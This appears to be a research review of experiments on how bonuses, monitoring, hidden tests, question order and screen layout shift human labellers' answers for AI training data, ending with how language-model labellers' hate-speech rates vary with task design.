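### More careful answers and answers that pay

A bonus can lead a labeller to look harder at each item or to choose the answer that seems most likely to earn money. Experiments that report only a rise in accuracy tend not to separate these effects. Proofreading comes close to separating them, because the researchers counted only real mistakes, which a worker could not find without reading. In most labelling tasks, a worker can more easily earn the bonus without looking at the item.

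Mao and colleagues asked 356 Mechanical Turk workers to look at graphs of stars' brightness and draw a box around any dip that might be a planet passing in front of the star. The researchers had added simulated dips to some of the graphs, so they knew where those were. One group earned about two cents for each box, another about three cents for each graph, and the third eight cents a minute. None of the payments depended on accuracy. The researchers set the rates so that the groups would earn similar amounts, which came to between $4.80 and $5.60 an hour.

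| Payment | Boxes per graph | Seconds per graph | Share of boxes that were right | Share of real dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per box | 1.90 | 28 | 64% | 49% |
| Per graph | 1.38 | 21 | 66% | 45% |
| Per minute | 1.35 | 35 | 71% | 50% |

Workers paid per minute spent more than 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph. They also found more of the real dips, and a larger share of their boxes was correct, as one would expect when people take more care.

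Workers paid per box drew 41% more boxes than the per-minute group but found no more of the real dips. They also spent less time on each graph, which may explain some of their mistakes. It can't explain the extra boxes, though, because the per-graph group worked even faster and drew far fewer. The most likely explanation is that a doubtful dip looked more like a planet when marking it earned two cents. Mao and colleagues suggest that workers may come to "see" more planets without intending to deceive. Whether or not the errors were deliberate, everyone paid per box had a reason to err in the same direction.

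In an earlier trial of the same task, the researchers set all three pay rates so that someone who worked like the unpaid volunteers on Planet Hunters, the astronomy project the task came from, would earn $4.80 an hour. Workers paid per box averaged about $11 an hour, and a few made more than $30. They worked faster than the volunteers and drew over 50% more boxes, even though the software allowed no more than eight boxes per graph.

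An experiment can remove the effect of effort by asking for an answer that requires none. The tutorial notes describe one by Siddharth Suri and colleagues, in which 175 Mechanical Turk workers rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received 25 cents plus 25 cents for each point they reported, and they knew that nobody could check. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5, but the reported average was 3.91. Since the highest possible average is 6, workers took roughly a sixth of the extra money available by lying.

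In another version, 232 workers each reported 30 die rolls, to test whether people would be more honest if a long run of lies could give them away. The average reported roll was 3.57, close to the 3.5 expected from a fair die, and only one person claimed a six every time. However, each point was worth only one cent in this version, so workers also had much less to gain from any one lie. Most people seem to have been fairly honest in both versions. Labelling differs from this task because a labeller can sincerely believe that a borderline message is "harmful", whereas a worker who reports a two as a six is plainly lying.

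For ordinary labelling, a better test would keep the bonus the same size and change what earns it. One group could earn a dollar for matching a carefully established answer, and another for matching most other labellers. The items would include some that the majority was known to get wrong. If the bonus only made people more careful, both groups should improve on those items. If people were guessing which answers would earn the bonus, the group rewarded for agreement would do worse on them. Researchers could run a similar test on the wheelchair task by asking wheelchair users which entrances they could get through, then checking whether the bonus brought labels closer to those judgements or only to the official key.

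Researchers could also tell labellers that only some kinds of item count towards the bonus. Greater care might carry over to the other items, whereas answers aimed at the reward should appear only on the items that count. But a labeller might reasonably save her effort for those items, so researchers would also need to look at the direction of her errors, as they can in the planet experiment.

### Short jobs with small stakes

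All these experiments were brief. The picture-comparison task took about nine minutes on average, and the planet task ended after an hour or 200 graphs. Participants usually took part once, so they had little chance to learn which shortcuts went unnoticed or to become exhausted. A bonus that makes someone more careful for five minutes may have less effect in the sixth hour of a shift, or more effect if she has had months to learn what gets rewarded when her work is checked.

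The stakes were also small. Participants could earn an extra dollar or £3 for a short job, and nobody risked losing an account they relied on for income. The effect of the payment guarantee on proofreaders suggests that even a small threat changes how people work, but it isn't a reliable guide to how they would respond to the threat of losing their livelihood.

Every task also had an answer that the researchers treated as correct. Preference labels usually have no such answer, so a bonus for them has to reward agreement with somebody. Shaw's penalty for disagreement is the closest to this, but he and his colleagues could still assess quality independently.

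Pay can also affect who stays to do the work. When the researchers in the planet study asked people why they had stopped, many said they were unsure whether they were doing the job well. Some feared their work would be rejected, and others did not want to submit bad data. Few mentioned reaching a time or money target. If people who doubt their answers leave early, the remaining labels come disproportionately from more confident people, even if nobody changes their answers to please the requester.

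## Experiments on being watched and tested

Hidden test questions catch careless labellers, and they may also make everyone more careful, since any item could be a test. An experiment needs to separate these two effects, because a company can improve its labels by discarding bad work even if no one changes how they answer.

### Hidden questions and attention checks

Liu and colleagues compared their hidden questions with instructed attention checks, which are common in online surveys. An instructed check includes an instruction to pick a particular answer, so anyone who reads the whole item should pass.

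The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific and showed each of them nine pairs of chatbot answers to harmful or doubtful requests, such as how to smuggle weapons past customs. Participants had to choose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were tests, taken from those that a reward model ranked as most certain. The other seven were ordinary items, chosen because they also had fairly clear answers. Half the participants saw the test pairs unaltered, while the other half saw them with a sentence added to the request that identified it as an attention check and stated which response would earn the bonus.

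Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both tests right. The job description warned them that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

| Type of test | Accuracy on ordinary items, passed both tests | Accuracy on ordinary items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% |

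The hidden questions separated better labellers from worse ones by 11 percentage points, and the instructed checks by 7. These gaps amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of an item per person, out of only seven ordinary items. Each type of test had only 45 participants, so the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

There are good reasons to expect a difference, though, because a hidden question requires the same judgement as the ordinary items, while an instructed check only requires the labeller to notice a sentence. These requirements can even conflict. One instructed check required participants to choose an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although their task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who skimmed the request but judged both answers correctly would have failed the check.

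Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden questions also influenced people's behaviour more strongly. The experiment can't establish this, because everyone faced tests and could earn the bonus. A third group with the same total pay and no tests would have shown whether testing made people more careful. The proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues comes closer to showing this, since workers found fewer mistakes when a guarantee of payment removed most of the threat.

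### When an evaluator can see how a label was made

Many labelling tools suggest an answer that the labeller can accept or reject, and the software can record each decision. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when someone who can influence a labeller's future work can see that record.

Almog used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to hire 450 Americans with experience in data annotation or similar jobs. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After making a first choice, the worker saw an AI suggestion and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist would score the workers to help decide which 30% could repeat it for $20.

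A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees switches |
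|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The fall in final accuracy was statistically significant, but the small difference in first answers was not. Final accuracy fell because workers rejected suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, without becoming better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the accuracy-only group's results, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the other workers.

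Almog explains this with a threshold rule. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below κ, the chance that the AI is right (85% here). If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she lowers the threshold to κ − λ, where λ is the expected penalty in units of accuracy.

A later part of the experiment suggests how large λ might be. Almog asked rehired workers to score one another's records, and paid them more for favouring whoever would be most accurate. These workers added about one point per percentage point of accuracy, but took off 0.36 points per percentage point of switching. If workers expected the specialist to do the same, λ would be 0.36 and the cut-off would fall to 49%. Someone 60% sure that a blurred shape was a dog would then keep "dog", even though the AI's answer had an 85% chance of being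 right.

Workers seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback. Of those who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the other workers. Almog also told some workers that the specialist already knew of their good record, but this made no difference to the labels.

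The images and the pay were the same for everyone, so the workers who kept too many of their own answers were giving performed responses. The accuracy-only group was also working for an evaluator, so the experiment measures the effect of making one more number visible. The full effect of being watched may be larger. The dataset might suffer less than the fall in accuracy suggests, because people who misidentify the same blurred truck may name different objects, and such errors partly cancel.

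By the same reasoning, if a platform treated labellers who often rejected its suggestions as careless, labellers would be pushed to accept too many. The resulting errors would be harder to remove because everyone would be copying the same wrong suggestions.

### When nothing depends on the observer's opinion

The Upwork workers wanted to be rehired, so they had a financial reason to manage the specialist's impression of them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment in which 220 people on Prolific did the same task without that reason. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct, and the observer's opinion of them had no consequences.

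All participants had to join a one- or two-minute video call with their cameras on to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that Almog would also use the call to compare their use of AI with the average. This group switched to the AI's answer on 4.5 percentage points fewer images than the other group, which switched on 44%. Their first answers were about as accurate as the other group's, but their final answers were less accurate (78.2% compared with 80.9%). Almog calculates that they replaced AI suggestions that were right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. Forty-two of them said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group.

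So people gave up some of their chance of a bonus to avoid brief embarrassment in front of a stranger. Participants from ethnic minorities reduced their use of AI much more than white participants, who showed no response. Only about 80 participants belonged to a minority and the analysis was exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat it. If the pattern holds, observation could create differences between groups of labellers that a developer would mistake for differences of opinion.

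Both of Almog's experiments used pictures with a correct answer. Labellers who judge whether a joke is racist have no such answer, and may have more reason to worry about what their rating reveals about them. A labeller who knows a reviewer can identify her might choose the rating that is easiest to defend, which on many projects would be the stricter one. Survey researchers call the wish to make a good impression social desirability bias. Almog mentions a university survey in which this bias led people to under-report their use of AI, even though little was at stake. Neither that survey nor the picture experiments can show how much the bias would change a rating of a racist joke.

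Observation can also change which mistakes people make. A tennis line call is a kind of label, since the umpire classifies each ball as in or out. Almog and other researchers studied professional matches in which Hawk-Eye, a computerised ball-tracking system, could publicly overrule umpires. They found that this review changed both the number and the kinds of mistakes umpires made. An umpire who expects the crowd to be angrier about one kind of mistake has a reason to lean towards making the other.

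However, people don't always do what an observer seems to want. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites tests by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the researchers' hypothesis did not alter the results. This is reassuring for online experiments in general, but less so for paid labelling, where the observer may decide whether a worker keeps their job.

### Writing for a human or a machine

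Language models now do some of the checking, which can cost far less than using people. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) spent $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade all the image captions in their experiment. Three graduate students graded the same captions for a total of $6,480, taking an average of 54 hours each.

The captions came from 208 people on Prolific, who each described 20 everyday scenes. They earned a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image, judged on whether it was interesting, effortful and accurate. Half knew that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the other half knew that a graduate student would.

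People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent nine seconds less on each. They were also nearly twice as likely to paste in text, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of using an outside tool. The pasted captions tended to be better than the rest. But among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT received lower grades from both students and a language model. The average caption written for ChatGPT may not have been worse, though, because those captions were also longer.

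Participants may have believed that a machine would reward length, or felt less embarrassed about giving it hurried work. The experiment shows that two companies with the same task, pay and criteria could collect different text because they announced different judges. If labellers wrote sample answers for a chatbot under these conditions, the developer who announced a machine judge might end up with a wordier chatbot. The experiment can't show which captions were closer to what people would typically write, because it had no group whose captions went unjudged.

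### Knowing that the work will train a machine

Labellers usually know that their answers will train an AI model, and knowing this could change their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

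In five studies, some participants learned that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game. WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' faculty, reports that each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing this after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained anything.

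The researchers did not ask about motives. People may have been trying to teach the machine to be fair, but Kool suggests in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Whatever the reason, the people training an AI differed from the others in a consistent direction. A developer who compared one group of paid labellers with another would not notice such a shift, because both groups would know what their work was for.

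Workers might also hold something back from AI that could replace them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment with 1,039 full-time American workers in ordinary jobs. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. One version also explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees' calls and screens.

Workers who saw that version were more likely to say they would refuse to document their work, to record a demonstration of it or to accept more monitoring. An index of these and similar answers rose by 35%. They were also more likely to say they would respond to monitoring by working more slowly or avoiding the monitored systems, but this 19% increase was not statistically significant.

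Most of these answers are stated intentions, and people may be bolder in a survey than with their manager. Cullen and colleagues therefore also asked participants for permission to train an AI survey-taker on their responses, a request they really could refuse. Most people agreed. Those who had seen the video about recordings were 3% less willing, but the difference was only marginally significant. They also asked for $13 more to take a long follow-up survey that would supply further training data, and for only $4 more when the researchers reminded them that other people might do it for less. The $13 increase was not statistically significant, and the smaller $4 increase is not firm evidence of an effect either.

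The paper's model explains why withholding could be rational. A worker does her job for two periods, and records of her work in the first train an AI that the company can use in the second. Because the company cannot specify in a contract exactly what she should reveal, her first wage does not depend on it. She chooses how much knowledge to reveal, k, to maximise

w − c(k) + ψγ × max(θ − α(k), 0).

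Here w is her first wage and c(k) is the trouble of hiding what she knows, which falls as she reveals more. The last term is her second wage, where θ is the value of her work, α(k) is what the AI could produce without her, γ is her share of the difference and ψ is the weight she gives to the future.

Suppose her work is worth $100 a day, she gets half of whatever she adds, and she cares equally about both periods. If she reveals everything, the AI can produce $60 worth of work without her, and her second wage falls from $50 to $20. If she hides enough to keep the AI at $30, her second wage is $35. She will hide that much as long as it costs her less than $15.

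Her reason to withhold her records also depends on her colleagues' choices. If their records alone would bring the AI to $58, hers add only $2, and hiding them protects $1 of her future wage. An ordinary labeller on a project with thousands of others is probably close to this position, so in the model she has little reason to withhold. A specialist whose reasoning few other people could supply has more. Most labellers would also learn little from the video, since they have already agreed to sell their judgements as training data.

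### Monitoring and performance in ordinary jobs

Research on electronic monitoring covers many more workplaces, though it rarely examines the content of workers' decisions. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 separate samples and found essentially no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitored workers reported slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10), and they engaged in slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources (0.09).

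These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies underestimate the effects on people in real jobs. This seems plausible, since one of those studies had students put wooden pegs in a box for only five minutes. Performance targets may make the effects on stress and satisfaction worse. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

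An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains saved fuel when they had a target. Almog and colleagues, by contrast, cite an experiment in which monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort, perhaps because people resented the distrust. The averages therefore give a company little reason to assume that tracking will improve its labels. They also don't show whether tracking would make labellers stricter, more cautious or more conventional, because measured output can stay the same while all of those change.

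### A trial of screen tracking

No known randomised trial has tested how screen tracking affects the content of labels. The closest known test is Almog's Upwork experiment, but its evaluator saw only two summary figures for each worker. Platforms such as Outlier track labellers much more closely.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could hire experienced labellers for several weeks, track none of them for the first few days, and then randomly assign them to three equal groups. The first group would continue without tracking. The second would use software that took screenshots, with a credible promise that the company would use these only to confirm hours. The third would use the same software, but a reviewer would look at the screenshots when deciding whom to keep. Pay, guidelines and hidden tests would be the same for everyone. If only the third group changed their answers,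 the cause would be the prospect of judgement rather than the recording itself.

The items should include some with well-established answers, to measure accuracy, and some borderline messages about race, sex or politics, to test whether ratings shift in one direction. They should also include pairs of chatbot answers, to test whether tracked labellers choose the longer or more cautious answer more often. Suppose labellers normally flag about 30% of the borderline messages, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between people. If each person rated 200 messages, about 190 labellers per group would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift.

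The same trial could test the effect of having to justify an answer. Half the labellers in each group would write a sentence explaining each rating of a sensitive message, knowing that a reviewer would read it with their name attached. The other half would write a sentence of similar length summarising the message. Without the summary task, researchers could not tell whether people had chosen ratings that were easy to defend or had become tired of typing.

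Some people would probably leave when the tracking began, and they might be the ones it would have affected most. The untracked labels from the first few days would show whether those who left had rated messages differently from those who stayed. The researchers could also offer everyone who left full pay to finish the remaining work without tracking. They could then compare the original groups, not only the people willing to be watched.

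## Experiments on effort, question order and screen layout

A labeller may change her answers because one takes less work than another, even when there is no bonus and nobody is watching. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue that survey findings should apply to labelling because a labelling screen works much like a web survey. Both give people something to consider and a few fixed answers to choose from.

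### Shortcuts in surveys

In survey researchers' simplest model, answering a question takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches her memory, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the available answers. Many people cut these steps short and settle for an answer that seems good enough, which researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents don't read every option in a list. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know what a word means. Some say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the content, a habit called acquiescence. These shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer.

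Motivated misreporting, in which respondents answer falsely to avoid follow-up questions, is more deliberate. A shopping survey might ask whether the respondent bought a coat last year and, if she did, what it cost, where she bought it and how she paid. It then asks the same questions about shoes. By the time she is asked about hats, she has learned that "no" is the quicker answer. Researchers can detect this by asking another group all the yes-or-no questions first, before respondents know how much work a "yes" will bring. People usually say yes more often in this grouped format.

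Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found that the format generally mattered more when there were more filter questions and when the follow-ups were harder. Both results fit the idea that people learn to avoid work. But a difference between the formats doesn't show which one is more accurate, since people might say yes too readily in a long run of yes-or-no questions. The researchers could check some of the answers and were surprised to find no evidence that grouping made them more accurate.

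Later evidence was more favourable to the grouped format. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, found that respondents learn which answers trigger follow-ups and begin to say no. By linking their telephone survey to administrative records, they also found that the grouped answers were more accurate and that acquiescence was a weaker explanation for the gap between formats. The misreporting did not always occur, though.

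A survey respondent might meet a dozen such questions in her life, while a labeller may answer the same one hundreds of times in a week, so the labeller has far more opportunity to learn how much work each answer creates.

### An answer that ends the task

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the structure of a labelling task affects judgements of hate speech. According to the researchers' slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people on Prolific labelled the same 20 tweets, each using one of three layouts. In the first, labellers answered a single question by choosing hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the second, they said whether the tweet contained hate speech and, if not, whether it contained offensive language. In the third, they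 said whether the tweet contained offensive language and, if so, whether it contained hate speech.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the resulting rates for the two labels. The "neither" column below is what remains.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither | First answer that ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% | Any |
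| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% | Yes |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% | No |

The 33.8% in the last row must be tweets that labellers called offensive but not hateful, because labellers in that group saw the hate speech question only after answering yes to the question about offensive language.

Labellers gave the quicker answer more often in both two-step layouts than with the single question. They chose "yes, hate speech" about five percentage points more often when that answer ended the task, and left about eight points more of the tweets unflagged when "no, not offensive" ended it. Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, could explain the extra hate speech labels, but it should also have led to more yes answers to the offensive language question, and there were fewer.

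Motivated misreporting could therefore explain both shifts, but so could other things. People who see the hate speech question on its own may say yes to a merely rude tweet because they have no milder option. If labellers instead learn to misreport to save effort, the effect should be absent on the first tweet and grow over the next few, so comparing early and late answers would help separate the two explanations. This much misreporting would also be surprising, because a labeller could avoid at most 20 short answers.

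The experiment also offered half the labellers a "don't know" button. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose it and that offering it did not change the overall distribution of labels. A labeller who only wanted to avoid thinking could have pressed it every time. Perhaps paid workers would rather give a wrong "no", which can pass for an opinion, because a long run of "don't know" answers looks like bad work.

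### Removing the shortcut

Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which labellers had to answer both questions regardless of their answer to the first, and could call a tweet both hateful and offensive. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for a fixed hourly wage.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
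|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In the two layouts with two screens per tweet, changing the order of the questions shifted the hate speech rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in the 2022 experiment. One would expect this if much of the earlier difference came from people skipping the second question. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different sets of tweets and only the earlier one forced a choice between the labels.

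The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use this layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Survey researchers have found that a list of tick boxes encourages people to choose the first one or two that seem right and ignore the rest, while separate questions make them consider each option. But separate questions also encourage acquiescence, which would raise the rates on the other four layouts. Administrative records could settle such a dispute for the telephone survey, but no such record exists for whether a tweet is offensive.

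When people worked through all the tweets for one label and then started again for the other, they used each label less if it came second. The rate for offensive language was 59.0% when it came first and 54.4% when it came second, and the rates for hate speech were 33.5% and 31.8%. People had already been through up to 50 screens when they started on the second label. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible reason why the second set of labels might be worse. They also found differences between models trained on the labels from the five layouts.

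Labellers share these shifts, so hiring more people would not remove them. It would only average out personal leanings, which Eckman and colleagues compare to the slight effect that each survey interviewer has on the answers she collects. If these leanings made labellers' rates of flagging tweets vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average over 100 labellers would have a standard deviation of one point, but a five-point shift caused by the screen would stay at five. In the 2022 experiment, differences between labellers explained only about 3% of the variation in the labels.

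### What the labeller saw before

Labels can depend on the order of the items as well as the order of the questions. In the 2022 experiment, labellers marked moderately severe tweets as hate speech 51% of the time just after seeing a less hateful tweet, but 33% of the time after a more hateful one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. For example, a rude remark seems milder after a vicious one. The researchers treat the result as preliminary.

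Contrast has nothing to do with pay or saving effort, so a volunteer reading the tweets out of curiosity would probably show it too. A person's typical response to an item therefore depends partly on what came before it. Any comparison between typical and performed responses has to use the same order for both, or randomise it for both.

Random order also turns most of the contrast effect into noise, because each tweet follows a mild one for some labellers and a vicious one for others. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) warns that active learning, in which the model being trained selects the items people label next, lacks this protection. If the model selects a run of extreme cases and then a doubtful one, all the labellers may underrate the doubtful one.

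Labels can also drift over a session regardless of what the neighbouring items contain. Beck and other researchers estimated this drift in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024). According to Beck's thesis, people became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items, though the effect was small.

People may have become tired, got used to the language, or learned to apply the definitions more strictly. Stricter labelling would be an improvement, but without a correct answer for each statement, we can't tell from the falling rate which of these happened. Randomising the order would not stop the drift from lowering the overall rate, because every labeller goes from fresh to experienced within the session. A small drift over dozens of items is also weak evidence of what happens over weeks of work.

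### A new screen for preference labels

Far less is known about how layout affects preference labels. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six of Google's in-house labellers, who had spent at least six months judging machine-written summaries. The labellers normally chose the best of five summaries. In a new interface, they could highlight a word to see everywhere it occurred in the article and the summaries, and they were asked to rank as many of the best summaries as they wished.

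Gooding and colleagues measured how well the labellers agreed on the best summary with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one, even though designers had built the new screen to address the labellers' complaints. However, the labellers had a harder task on the new screen and were not used to the tool. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so some of the drop may have been temporary. The pilot did not randomly assign labellers to screens and can't separate the effect of layout from that of practice.

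The study did find another kind of performed response. All six labellers wrote that the highlighting tool was useful, but one had never highlighted a word, and use among the others varied widely. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may have praised the tool to protect their jobs, though some may not have got used to it yet. The labellers received a daily rate regardless of how much they did, so paying people for their time does not necessarily make them candid with their employer.

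### Checking a label that software suggests

In pre-annotation, software proposes a label and the labeller accepts or corrects it. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but accepting usually takes one click, while correcting takes more thought and sometimes more typing. People also tend to trust what is already on the screen. Eckman and colleagues describe a similar problem in surveys, where respondents who are reminded of their previous answer tend to say it still applies.

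Agreement scores can miss errors that come from accepting software's suggestions, as they can with other shortcuts that labellers share. Suppose software labels a photograph of a lorry as a bus. Without that suggestion, five people might answer lorry, lorry, lorry, van and tractor, and the majority would be right. If three of them accept "bus" instead, the majority is wrong and the agreement score is no lower. Beck points out that several studies reporting good results from pre-annotation measured quality by agreement between people who had all seen the same suggestions.

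In *Bias in the Loop*, the 2025 experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck and colleagues tested what makes people accept wrong suggestions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. A typical screen showed the AI's figure of 533 for the company's 2020 emissions in a certain category, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

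The experiment randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants who marked a figure as wrong had to enter the right one. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The last seven suggestions were the same for everyone, four wrong and three right, and Beck and colleagues used only these to measure performance.

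Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). In regressions that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the reductions in corrections and wrongful rejections remained significant, but the difference in accuracy did not.

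Beck and colleagues present this finding more strongly in the abstract than in the results section, where they call it a "weak tendency" to avoid work. In the abstract, they write that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but they don't mention that accuracy held up. They also did not measure engagement separately from the number of corrections, and a person who checks a table carefully and finds that the AI was right makes no corrections.

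Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so people who accepted more suggestions indiscriminately would have become less accurate. For accuracy to rise by two points while the share of missed errors rose by one point, for example, the share of wrongful rejections would have had to fall by six points. Having to type a figure must therefore have deterred mostly mistaken objections. People may have dropped the objections they were least sure of to save effort, or they may have looked for the right figure, found the one the AI had given, and changed their minds. A record of people who clicked "incorrect" and then went back would help to distinguish between these explanations.

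The balance between the two errors depends on how accurate the software's suggestions are. If 95% are right, a requirement that discourages wrongful rejections will probably raise overall accuracy, but it also makes the other 5% harder to catch, and the company is paying people to find those errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each suggestion is right and another supply the missing values, so that nobody in the first group saves work by accepting a suggestion.

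The other two factors made no clear difference. Participants who had just seen three wrong suggestions in a row treated the next seven much as others did. The bonus slightly increased corrections, including mistaken ones, but did not improve accuracy. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so it was worth about 7.5p to them, and many may have thought they had no chance.

Difficulty affected accuracy far more than any of these conditions did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A bonus can't help someone apply a rule they don't understand, as in the wheelchair experiment by Laux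 and colleagues. The experiment also can't show how much people relied on the AI, because no group did the task without suggestions.

### People who like AI

Beck and colleagues also found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI and automation accepted more of the AI's errors. Sceptics changed more figures, including more that were already right, but were still more accurate overall. In the abstract, the researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics.

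This part of the study was not randomised, because researchers cannot assign attitudes. They measured attitude with six questions in a separate survey a week earlier, which reduced the risk that the questions would influence the task. But only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who took the survey came back. The researchers filled the remaining places with people who had never answered the questions, and they made up more than half of the final sample. The regressions adjusted for demographics and time, but sceptics may also have been better at reading tables or more careful in general.

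The mix of suggestions favoured sceptics as well. Someone who rejected all seven scored suggestions without reading them would have got 57% right, compared with 43% for accepting them all. The average participant got about 67%, only ten points better than rejecting everything. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, a general tendency to doubt it would have been much less useful and might have done harm. The result is a reason to include both sceptics and enthusiasts among the people who check suggestions, but it doesn't show that a company should hire only sceptics.

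Workers in Almog's Upwork experiment made the opposite error, rejecting good suggestions because an evaluator could see how often they had switched. Whether labellers trust software too much or too little depends on what they lose by accepting a suggestion and on who is watching.

### Replacing people with language models

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using a language model to label data, since a model doesn't get bored, worry about its approval rating or try to save clicks. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, using the same 3,000 tweets as Kern and colleagues. They gave the tweets to seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and repeated every test three times.

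The researchers kept the instructions and definitions the same but varied the design of the task in three ways. They asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, together with hate speech first, or together with offensive language first. They presented the tweets one at a time or in batches of six. They also asked the model to state its confidence in each label in some designs but not in others. This gave twelve designs, any of which a sensible researcher might have picked.

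The labels hardly changed between runs with the same model and design (median kappa 0.91). Changing the design but not the model lowered median agreement to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range came from the choice of model. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

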